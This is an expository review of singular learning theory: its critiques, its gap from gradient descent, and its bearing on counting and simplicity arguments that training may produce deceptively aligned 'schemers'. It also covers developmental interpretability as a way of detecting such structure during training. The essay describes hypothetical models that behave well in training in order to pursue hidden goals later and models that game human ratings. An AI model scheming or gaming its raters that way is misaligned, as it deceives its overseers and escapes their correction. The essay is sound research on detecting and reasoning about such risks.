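Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. Large networks can fit random labels, so most of the functions that fit the training data would do badly on new examples, and an explanation must identify what favours the ones that do well. Skalse's main objection is that a low learning coefficient need not correspond to a simple function.

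Skalse's example is a learning machine for polynomials of degree four, with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. Skalse argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the machine will tend to learn f(x) = x⁴ rather than the simpler f(x) = 1, because x⁴ lets the parameters move freely in more directions. But Skalse overlooks the freedom in the unused terms, where a product with one factor at zero stays zero however the other factors vary. If there are enough data to determine the polynomial, λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant.

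Lau and colleagues built a cleaner example to concede the point. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at the identity and only 1/16 at the table, so the random table is far easier to represent in this model. Suppose the loss relative to each function is the square of the other function's weight in the mixture. Then about 56 percent of the values of w keep the loss relative to the table within 0.0001, while only 0.13 percent do so for the identity.

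Skalse traces the problem to the theory's generality. A Bayesian learner's preferences depend on its prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and Skalse says singular learning theory abstracts away from both. This is mostly true of the prior, which affects only the bounded remainder in the free energy as long as the prior is positive near the solution. But the theory does not abstract away from the map, because the learning coefficient is a function of it, as Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in a comment on the post.

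A weaker version of Skalse's conclusion still holds. Watanabe's theorem applies to every sufficiently smooth map, including one that favours lookup tables, so the theorem alone cannot explain what is special about neural networks. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the LLC paper, replied to Skalse that the LLC measures how hard it is to represent a distribution with a given model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the distribution's intrinsic complexity. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalize at all, but he agreed that why neural networks in particular do so on natural data is still an open question.

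Skalse's own explanation of generalization is that simple functions occupy exponentially more of a neural network's parameter space than complicated ones, and that training resembles picking at random from the parameter settings that fit the data. Skalse thinks low coefficients probably go with simple functions in real networks, but that assuming this makes Watanabe's theory unnecessary for explaining generalization. The theory may still be useful for other purposes, and Skalse expects it could give a good account of sudden changes during training.

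A measure of complexity relative to a given architecture is the right kind for predicting what that architecture will learn. But we cannot judge this complexity by intuition, which is a difficulty for alignment. Whether "go to the coin" or "move right" has the lower LLC depends on the network and on how its inputs encode the game, even though "go to the coin" may sound more complicated.

### Finite data and nearly singular networks

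Watanabe's formula becomes exact as the number of data points n goes to infinity while the number of parameters stays fixed. Modern networks have so many parameters that this limit may be irrelevant to them. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts the theorem but argues that in the worst case, the data needed for the formula to become accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He does not think this argument is strong by itself, since many approximations work well long before theory guarantees them.

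Vaintrob's other objection is that exact singularities are fragile. In the example with loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², the tiny second term changes the true coefficient from 1/4 to 1/2, although with a million examples the posterior would behave almost exactly as if the coefficient were 1/4. Real data and finite-precision arithmetic would produce many such terms. Some redundancies built into the architecture, such as rescaling, survive, but he thinks their effect is small compared with the near-singularity that researchers measure.

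Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory fails. One is modular addition, in which a network learns to add whole numbers and take the remainder after division by a fixed number. Mean-field theory, a different approximation from physics, predicts that each neuron's input weights behave like an independent random draw from a fixed distribution. Vaintrob says experiments confirm this. The number of neurons and the shape of that distribution then determine the leading term of the free energy, rather than any single singular point. The corresponding coefficient is not a rational number, whereas Watanabe's λ must be rational.

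The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. How hard this is depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions. To apply singular learning theory, one would treat the small values as exactly zero and the rest as clearly larger. But in trained networks the values fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th largest, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the 100th value is 0.158 of the largest and the 101st is only 0.4 percent smaller, so no clear gap separates the small values from the rest. Vaintrob reports that the resulting prediction gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong.

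Murfet's answer to worries about the infinite-data limit is that we have to find out by experiment how well the formula works at a given n. The results on deep linear networks are good evidence that the estimator can work in high dimensions. They are weaker evidence against Vaintrob's second objection, because Lau and colleagues generated the labels with a target network, which guaranteed that some parameter setting would fit the truth exactly.

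Vaintrob still values the experiments with λ̂, including his own work with Nina Panickssery, which found that λ̂ tracks how much information it takes to describe a network's algorithm for modular addition. He thinks λ̂ is better understood as a heat capacity, a quantity that is meaningful at any temperature, whether or not it arises from a singularity. On that view, an estimate of 22 describes how the loss responds to noise of a certain size. Watanabe's theorem then no longer guarantees that the estimate predicts generalization or posterior preference, so researchers have to establish the link by experiment.

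### From the posterior to gradient descent

The two-weight network with loss a²b² shows how gradient descent can differ from Bayesian learning. With very small steps and no noise, gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so from a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 it ends at a = 0.74 and b = 0, well away from the crossing of the axes. The posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on a starting point, and it favours the crossing. The square where both weights are within 0.1 of zero makes up 1 percent of the space but contains 18 percent of the area where the loss is below 0.0001.

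Real training uses small batches, which add noise and bring it closer to Bayesian sampling. Under some conditions, the Langevin dynamics that Lau and colleagues use in their estimator can also approximate this training. But an average over time can replace an average over all possible states only when a system is ergodic, meaning that over a long time it visits every state in proportion to its probability. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an essay promoting the theory, acknowledges that stochastic gradient descent is not ergodic and that the theory lacks a way to translate from training to posterior averages.

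Despite the other criticisms, Skalse does not think this gap matters much, because gradient descent behaves similarly to Bayesian sampling in experiments. Louis (2024) describes one piece of evidence, a bound on generalization error that is proven only for exact Bayesian training but gave fairly tight predictions for conventionally trained networks on small image datasets. Agreement about average error is encouraging, but two learning methods with the same average error could still differ in how often they find a particular rare solution.

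Grokking shows more clearly how training for longer differs from Bayesian learning with more data. A network learning modular addition may fit its training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improve. Cullen and colleagues point out that the dataset size, n, stays fixed throughout. The crossover at 671,000 examples describes what happens when a Bayesian learner gets more data, so it cannot by itself predict the training step at which a network will switch. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent at step t has the same preferences as the posterior for some n that grows with t. Cullen and colleagues avoid that assumption. In their account, the LLC determines which solution is statistically preferred, and the training dynamics determine when the network reaches it. They found that the estimated LLC tracks the onset of generalization,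 which is the kind of link researchers need to detect new structure as it forms.

Levine states the gap as a precise problem, which he calls "opposing staircases". A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns its correlations one at a time, so its loss falls in steps. On each flat stretch between drops, the network is near a saddle, a point where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The conjecture is that complexity rises in matching steps, one for each drop in the loss. A proof would connect the path of gradient descent to the quantity that governs Bayesian generalization, in a model where mathematicians can calculate both.

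The LLC is defined only at a minimum, so part of the problem is finding the right measure of complexity at a saddle. Some settings near a saddle have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of settings that are at least nearly as good does not shrink to zero. Lau and colleagues' estimator will run there, but the estimate can be negative if the samples drift toward lower loss. Levine suggests measuring the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent with which that volume shrinks as ε shrinks.

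This candidate moves in the wrong direction in the smallest example, a two-weight network that should copy its input, with loss (ab − 1)². Training from small weights starts near the saddle at a = b = 0, where the loss is 1. The loss near the saddle is approximately 1 − 2ab, so the settings whose loss is within ε of 1 satisfy |ab| ≤ ε/2. Their area shrinks like ε ln(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At the solutions, where ab = 1, the exponent is 1/2. The proposed measure therefore falls along with the loss, and proving the conjecture would require a different measure or a restriction that excludes networks like this one.

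## Simplicity and counting arguments about deceptive alignment

Some researchers argue that training is more likely to produce a deceptively aligned model than an aligned one, because there are more ways to be deceptive or because deceptive models are simpler. Both claims depend on how one counts models, and singular learning theory offers a definite way to count them.

### The argument and its premises

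Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word "schemer" for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could lead a model to do this. A model that wanted the world to contain as many gold coins as possible might behave well until nobody could stop it from making them, and so might a model that wanted stamps or paperclips. A model that performs well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal. The counting argument builds on this with three premises:

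1. Among the models that would perform well in training, far more are deceptive than aligned.
2. Training picks from these models roughly in proportion to their numbers.
3. Nothing else about training favours aligned models enough to outweigh this.

If all three are true, training will probably produce a deceptive model. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which gives scheming substantial weight because many routes lead to it, unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues coherent goals and understands its own situation.

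In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) gives a more detailed argument. He assumes the training examples are so varied and difficult that only a model that fully understands what its developers want can perform perfectly. He compares the three kinds of model that could do so to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal follows it because he fears punishment. There is only one way to be Christ and there are several ways to be Luther, but there are a huge number of ways to be Pascal, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal.

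Hubinger then restates this in terms of simplicity. Suppose a model consists of knowledge about the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ in how much information their objectives take to specify. Christ's objective has to spell out everything the developers want, and Luther's has to point to it correctly. Pascal's can be as short as "gold coins", since the model can work out that behaving well now will bring more gold coins later. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, the aligned objectives get longer, but the deceptive one does not.

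Carlsmith thinks the saving is small. Schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer saves only the information needed to pick out one of these concepts as the goal. For example, if a model already has a million concepts, picking one takes about 20 bits. A schemer would then be simpler only if the extra machinery for scheming took fewer than 20 bits. The saving would be larger if the model had no ready-made concept of what the developers want, but Hubinger himself assumes that it fully understands this.

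Deceptive models also need more computation, because they must repeatedly reason from their real goal to the conclusion that they should behave well. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any gain in simplicity. Hubinger agrees that deceptive models are slower, but doubts that this will keep training from producing them. Developers build larger models so that they can do more computation, and he points to an experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalized worst.

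He is also unsure how strongly training favours deception. If the advantage is 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, he thinks fairly simple changes to training might overcome it. An advantage of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

### Counting functions and counting settings

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. One of their examples is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 different functions get all the training problems right. Almost all of these give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training were equally likely to pick any of these functions, the network would almost certainly have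 failed to learn addition, but it did learn it.

Neural networks can also learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on everything else. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalized well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand, in which we draw a triangle with equal sides and its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we describe the process that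 produces the line. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

A commenter on that post replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any rule for picking goals, unless someone designed the rule to favour them. The post's author answered that only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences that produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Training is also a selection process, so we need to know what it selects for.

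One reply to Belrose and Pope is that we should count the settings that produce a function, not the functions themselves. For example, suppose a computer runs a very long string of random bits, where the first part is the program and the rest is spare. A program that memorizes the training problems in the addition example must contain 992 answers of about 14.3 bits each, or about 14,200 bits in total. It can answer all other problems with whatever spare bits come next. All the memorizing programs together therefore make up about 1 in 2^14,200 of the strings, even though they compute an astronomical number of different functions. If a program that really adds takes 1,000 bits, it makes up a vastly larger share, 1 in 2^1,000. Counting strings therefore predicts that the computer will learn to add.

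This answers the parody but does not refute Hubinger's argument, because a deceptive program can work out the training answers, as an aligned program does, instead of storing them. Its goal can also come from the spare bits. A particular goal that takes 50 bits makes up only 1 in 2^50 of the deceptive programs, but there are 2^50 such goals, so the two numbers cancel. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made the same point by observing that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". The counting and simplicity arguments are then the same argument, which depends on whether the machinery for deception takes more bits than specifying the right goal.

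In response to the essay, Hubinger said he had always meant to count parameter settings, not functions. He added that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do this properly. Belrose and Pope reject indifference in any form, but a count of settings doesn't have to rely on it. Engineers choose the distribution of a network's starting weights, so we can ask how much probability that distribution gives to each kind of network.

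### What the posterior adds

Singular learning theory turns this into a calculation. Hubinger's assumption that all three kinds of model perform perfectly means that their losses are equal. In the formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use to compare a misaligned solution with an aligned one, the loss term then disappears, and the leading term that remains is

ln(odds of deception) ≈ Δλ ln n

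where Δλ is the LLC of the aligned solution minus that of the deceptive one, and n is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, ln n is about 20.7, so Δλ = 5 gives log-odds of about 104 nats. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit.) This means odds of about 10^45 to 1 in favour of deception. In the same setting, Hubinger's 10 bits correspond to a Δλ of only one third, and his 10,000 bits to a Δλ of about 334.

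Very little structure can produce a difference of 5. A weight whose value the training loss fixes adds 1/2 to the LLC, as it would in a regular model, and a weight that can vary freely adds nothing. Suppose ten weights determine which long-term goal a schemer has, and the schemer behaves perfectly in training whatever the goal is, so these weights can vary freely. If the aligned model needs the same ten weights to have particular values, Δλ is 5.

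Hubinger and Carlsmith both describe this freedom without the mathematics. Hubinger notes that once a model is deceptive, gradient descent does not push its goal in any direction, because every long-term goal produces the same behaviour. Carlsmith says the goal might therefore "float around", which he counts as a difficulty for a schemer trying to protect its goal. But this freedom also raises the schemer's posterior probability, because a region in which the goal can drift has more volume.

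By the same formula, other differences could easily outweigh this one. The table gives rough effects on the log-odds of deception with a billion examples.

| How the deceptive solution differs from the aligned one | Effect in nats |
|---|---|
| Ten weights that set its goal are free to vary | +104 |
| It comes in a trillion separate versions with different goals | +28 |
| Its extra reasoning holds 20 more weights in place | −207 |
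| It makes one extra mistake per million examples, each adding 1 nat to the loss | −1,000 |

The number of separate goals has surprisingly little influence because only its logarithm enters the calculation. A trillion goals add 28 nats, the same as a Δλ of about 1.3. So if goals are separate points in parameter space, their variety is weak evidence for deception. Variety matters much more if a model can move continuously from one goal to another without changing its training behaviour.

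That requires a model whose goal is separate from its abilities, and Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one. They argue that maintaining a general-purpose planner that can serve any goal is inefficient, and that networks do better when they specialize in their task. In their view, a trained model has a collection of habits that different situations activate, and "goal" is a description that people apply to the resulting behaviour. Changing such a model's goal would mean changing its habits, which would affect its training loss, so the weights involved would not be free to vary. Carlsmith also considers it plausible that goals and abilities will be intertwined.

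The last row of the table is the most serious problem for the premise that nothing outweighs the numbers. The loss term grows in proportion to n, so the premise requires the two losses to be almost exactly equal. With a billion examples, an average loss only 0.0000001 higher would nearly cancel the 104 nats. The extra reasoning that Carlsmith expects to slow schemers down would easily cause a larger difference if it ever made them perform worse.

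Small differences in loss can also favour deception. Human raters may sometimes reward an answer that merely looks good. A model that aims to help will lose reward on these examples, while one that aims for high ratings will not. If the helpful model's loss is 1 nat higher on one example in every million, then over a billion examples the log-odds would shift by 1,000 nats towards the model that aims for ratings. That model need not be a schemer, since high ratings could be its final goal, but a schemer would benefit just as much.

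Log-odds of hundreds of nats, in either direction, make one outcome nearly certain. If training behaved like the posterior, nearly every run with the same architecture and data would have that outcome. Carlsmith's 25 percent would then describe our uncertainty about which outcome it is, not the share of runs that produce schemers.

### Can anyone measure the sign of Δλ?

LLC estimates are probably too imprecise for this purpose. With a billion examples, their random error is about 5 when the LLC is 1,000 and about 16 when it is 10,000. A difference of 5 between two models would therefore be hard to detect unless their errors largely cancelled, which might happen if researchers used the same data for both.

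Systematic errors could be worse. A 1 percent bias in an LLC of 10,000 is 100, or 20 times the Δλ of 5 in question, and sampler settings can change an estimate by far more than 1 percent. Detecting a Δλ of 5 in a large model would be like detecting half of one hidden unit in the example from Cullen and colleagues.

Even a perfect estimator would have nothing to measure yet, because no one has exhibited a deceptive solution and an aligned solution with equal training loss in a real model, let alone shown that they lie in separate regions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe such a pair as a hypothetical example and give no values for the two coefficients.

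### Measuring volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volumes in real networks without using the LLC. They estimate the probability that random starting weights fall in a neighbourhood of a trained network where the outputs barely change. Their usual limit is an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the trained network's outputs.

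To estimate this, Scherlis and Belrose move away from the trained weights in a random direction until they reach the limit, and record the distance r. In a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. This average is extremely hard to estimate because the longest directions dominate it, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. With a million weights, a direction in which the neighbourhood extends 1 percent further counts about 10^4,321 times as much. They reduce the problem by sampling more often from directions in which the network's output is likely to change slowly, then correcting for this choice. To find these directions, they use Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent that keeps a running record of the size of each weight's gradients. Their estimates are still more likely to be too low than too high, and they do not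 know how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights. Computers normally store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the starting distribution is an inefficient way to describe trained weights. In either case, such numbers may not accurately measure a model's real complexity.

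Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to do badly on a held-out set of images. Both learned the training images, but the poisoned network generalized worse and had a smaller estimated volume. The difference in volume appeared even when they estimated it using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, and this reversed only after about 30,000 steps.

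The result supports the reply to the overfitting parody, because networks that generalize badly exist but occupy less of parameter space. It is much weaker evidence about deception. A poisoned network has to encode mistakes on many particular images, much as a memorizing program has to store 992 answers. A schemer's bad behaviour would follow from a short rule, so it might not require as much extra information.

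Another result counts against measuring the difference by Δλ ln n. Scherlis and Belrose found that as they tightened the limit on KL divergence, the volume shrank with an exponent of about N/2, the value for a regular model. If this holds for both networks, their exponents are equal and the difference lies in the constant in front, which the leading terms of Watanabe's formula leave out. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this happens because they compare outputs instead of losses, or because the distribution of starting weights cuts off the flat directions. The scale of the tolerance could also explain it. With a billion examples, the tolerance that matters to the posterior is about 10⁻⁹, but their method runs into rounding errors on the image classifiers at about 10⁻⁶.

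Their measurement also covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network, while the counting argument concerns all deceptive networks together. If deceptive solutions form many separate regions, each region could have less volume than the aligned solution even if their total volume is larger. Nobody knows how to count these regions in a real network.

Volume matters only if it affects which networks training selects. Scherlis and Belrose cite work on very simple tasks in which researchers repeatedly picked random weights until a network fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent, which suggests that volume explains much of what training finds. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior, and propose the weaker hypothesis that it chooses between whole regions in proportion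 to their volume. Even this may be less true of Adam, which they suggest partly undoes the advantage of functions with large volumes. That would explain why Adam often generalizes worse than simpler methods.

### The debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares popularized a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that many different motives could make an AI system act friendly in training, that most of these would lead to disaster in a much more powerful system, and that the preferences of a mature AI are therefore "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) parody this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In their example, a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office. Most of the possible motives for sharing them are not generous, and one is a plot to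 poison everyone, but we do not take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

The parody shows that a list of possible motives proves little by itself. But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison their colleagues. Barnett and colleagues think the friendly behaviour of current models in millions of conversations gives us similar knowledge about AI. This behaviour is reasonable evidence about current models, but weaker evidence about a model capable of scheming, because such a model would behave the same way in those conversations.

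In an online discussion of the book's argument, one critic used singular learning theory to argue that the huge number of parameter settings that fit the training data might not matter if they all compute similar functions. Other findings suggest that training is more predictable than the book implies. Researchers have found low-loss paths between the results of separate training runs, and models trained on different data can learn internal representations so similar that one model can use another's. A defender of the book replied that the simplest function that fits the data may still not be the one the developers intended. The critic agreed that a more careful counting argument could succeed.

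The critic's point holds only for the training data. If a schemer has ten free weights, their different settings all compute the same function in training but different functions after release. So singular learning theory does not show that the many settings are harmless. It does not support the book's conclusion either, because most weight changes that have no effect in training might lead to incoherent behaviour, or no behaviour at all, rather than the pursuit of an alien goal.

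The coin-collecting agent is a more encouraging example. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that researchers corrected the agent by moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes. The agent learned to go for the coin, even though many strange policies would also have fit the altered data.

Loss explains a large part of this success. If the coin's position is random in 2 percent of episodes, an agent that always moves right fails about 10,000 times in a million. Those failures are enough to rule out "move right" even if it is much simpler than the intended policy. Many strange policies would still remain, so the fact that the agent learned the intended one suggests that simplicity helped. But Hubinger's argument is about a schemer, which would also collect the coin wherever the researchers put it. Moving the coin more often would not distinguish the schemer from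 an aligned agent, because added training data rules out a wrong solution by exposing its mistakes, and the schemer would make none.

### When the route matters

The geometry weakens the version of the argument that counts goals or functions, because their number enters the formula only through its logarithm. It gives the simplicity version a definite meaning and shows that a small structural advantage could be decisive, but it does not determine which side has that advantage. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less. The formula does not support that much confidence, since 10 free weights would be enough to favour deception, nor does it support Hubinger's view that deception is the default, since 20 extra weights held in place would more than reverse the result.

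Both the prior and the architecture affect the answer. The leading formula omits the terms that depend on the prior, but these can be large in networks with billions of weights. The architecture matters more directly, because it determines which weights a solution needs and how freely they can vary. Belrose and Pope argue, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly once it sees a chance to escape. If they are right, today's architectures may make scheming harder to learn, but a different architecture might not.

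None of this applies to a version of Hubinger's argument that depends on the route training takes. He thinks similar training runs may often produce very different models. In one experiment he cites, copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized in completely different ways. If training does depend on the route, which solution gradient descent reaches first matters more than the final volumes of the two solutions.

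Hubinger expects gradient descent to produce a deceptive model before an aligned one. Early in training, a model might acquire a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins. It might then learn how its training works and what the developers want, while its own goal still matches this only roughly. Gradient descent could use this understanding to correct the goal gradually, which would take many steps. Or it could make the existing goal long-term, which would give the model a reason to do whatever the developers want until training ends. Hubinger thinks the second change is shorter and brings a larger immediate gain. Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could turn an honest model into a schemer through small steps that each improve performance. The posterior cannot settle this disagreement, because it describes where a Bayesian learner ends up, not the order in which a network acquires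 its abilities.

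## Detecting dangerous structure as it forms

Tests after training may never detect a deceptive model, but the model must have become deceptive during training. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training by watching for changes in the geometry of the loss. The researchers who proposed it in 2023 hoped it would show evaluators when and where to look, and ideally let developers stop a training run if the model was becoming deceptive. In Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said he hopes to answer "someday" whether a model is planning a treacherous turn, a sudden betrayal after good behaviour.

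Using developmental interpretability as a safeguard requires four premises:

1. Dangerous structure forms in a transition, a fairly short part of training in which the network's way of computing changes.
2. The transition shows in the geometry of the loss.
3. Someone can tell what has formed.
4. This happens in time to act.

The method catches a dangerous structure only if all four premises hold. If each held 80 percent of the time, given the ones before it, the method would catch about 41 percent of dangerous structures.

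### Sudden and gradual change

Some harmless structures form quickly. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, trained for 50,000 steps. Most of the change in its induction heads came between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

How sudden this looks depends on the measure. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compare several measures for the same model. The induction heads' tendency to attend to the right earlier token rises mostly within those 8,500 steps, but their connection to the first-layer heads they rely on strengthens more gradually, from about step 2,000. A slow build-up like this would give researchers more warning if they measured the connections as well as the behaviour.

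A dangerous structure could form suddenly or gradually. On Hubinger's account, a model's rough goal becomes long-term in one short change, which would be a transition. But a model could also become a little more manipulative with each thousand rewarded answers, and then there might be no particular moment to detect.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, considers developmental interpretability one of the most interesting agendas in alignment, but doubts that it should center on phase transitions. She thinks explaining generalization is more important, and that singular learning theory could do this whether or not transitions matter. Alignment methods have to generalize correctly from limited data, so researchers need to know which conditions guarantee correct generalization, or at least rule out catastrophic failures.

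The agenda's founders claim that enough of what a network learns emerges in transitions to make them a useful way to organize research, though not that everything does. Another commenter thought they were understating their case, because a model changes slowly enough between transitions for observers to extrapolate, so sudden changes are the ones that safety researchers most need to catch. This argument is good for behaviour that observers can see but weaker for hidden goals, which could change slowly without anyone having a trend to extrapolate.

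Hoogland's later position is closer to Kosoy's. He told Filan that studying development is only one part of applying singular learning theory to alignment. Another part is studying how the geometry around a single finished network changes with the data, which might show how the network will generalize.

### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of their language model throughout training. They smoothed the resulting curve and marked a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which divided the run into five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched the stages.

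| Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common phrases and starts to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads learn to attend to the previous token, which induction heads need |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change |

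Similar divisions appeared in runs with other random seeds. This is decent evidence that large changes in structure affect the LLC, although Hoogland and colleagues have not established that one causes the other.

Their second experiment is closer to a safety problem. They trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated LLC fell over the same period, and they suspect this was partly because many weights shrank to zero. So the geometry changed as performance outside the training distribution got worse. But a falling LLC means a simpler network, which nobody would take as a warning by itself, and the researchers found the weakness by testing large inputs.

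*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem with transformers of 2.65 million parameters. Each input sequence came from a hidden task, a list of eight numbers that determined the outputs. Training used a fixed set of these tasks. A transformer could learn a general solution that works for any task, or a memorizing solution that assumes the task is from the training set.

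For example, suppose each task is a single slope and training uses only slopes of 1 and −1. In a new sequence, the first example has an input of 1 and an output of 3. At the experiment's noise level, the general solution estimates a slope of 2.67, while the memorizing solution estimates 1. The memorizing solution is more accurate on the training tasks but far off when the true slope is 3.

When training used between 16 and 128 tasks, the transformers first approached the general solution and then switched to the memorizing one, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose again. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the free-energy tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy. As this explanation requires, the estimated LLC of the memorizing solution grew with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of the general solution at about the number of tasks where the switch first appeared. However,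 they estimated the LLC only for fully trained transformers, so the results support their explanation but don't show that anyone could have used the LLC to detect the switch as it happened.

The experiment also bears on two concerns that Kosoy shares with other critics: nobody has explained how Bayesian inference relates to gradient descent, or what makes neural networks special among singular models. The agenda's founders reply to the first that transitions in Bayesian inference and in gradient descent both depend on the geometry of the same loss. Earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, had found rapid transitions under both, with matching jumps in the LLC. Carroll and colleagues' results fit this reply only partly. Bayesian theory predicts that the memorizing solution always replaces the general one eventually, but with 362 or more tasks the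 transformers kept the general solution until training ended. The researchers could not tell whether this was a real difference from Bayesian learning or whether the networks were too small or needed more training.

### Measuring one attention head at a time

A dangerous circuit might be too small to affect the LLC of a whole model. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to produce separate stages. In a large model, random error in the LLC estimate could also hide a small change.

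One solution is to measure a smaller part of the network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC of each of the 16 heads in the 3-million-parameter model by varying that head's weights and holding the rest fixed. If a head had an LLC of 50, the random error with a billion examples would be about 1, so a change of 5 would stand out. But if the same change were spread evenly over all 16 heads, each would change by about 0.3, which is less than the random error.

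The heads' LLCs started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shapes of their LLC curves, and the groups matched the heads' functions, which Wang and colleagues had worked out separately. Heads that memorized more phrases had higher LLCs, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had lower ones.

They also measured the LLC on other data. The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code. To check this, the researchers ablated each head (removed its output) and looked at which predictions worsened most. The head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for predicting punctuation and special characters.

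These results show that geometry can distinguish components with different functions in a tiny model. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that individual estimates are accurate, although they have reason to trust the ordering.

### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the second premise in Pythia-1B, a much larger language model with about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints (copies saved during training). They divided it into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token position separately.

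For the test, the researchers needed a mechanism they could identify without using the geometry. They chose bracket matching, in which the model reads nested brackets and must close the most recent one still open. By the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5 percent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also valid.

Ji and colleagues found a circuit of 26 components by removing components and altering their outputs. Early components encode the brackets and track which ones are open, and later ones read the required type and produce the answer. When the researchers erased the part of the network's activity that tracked the open brackets, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Erasing random parts of the same size hardly affected accuracy.

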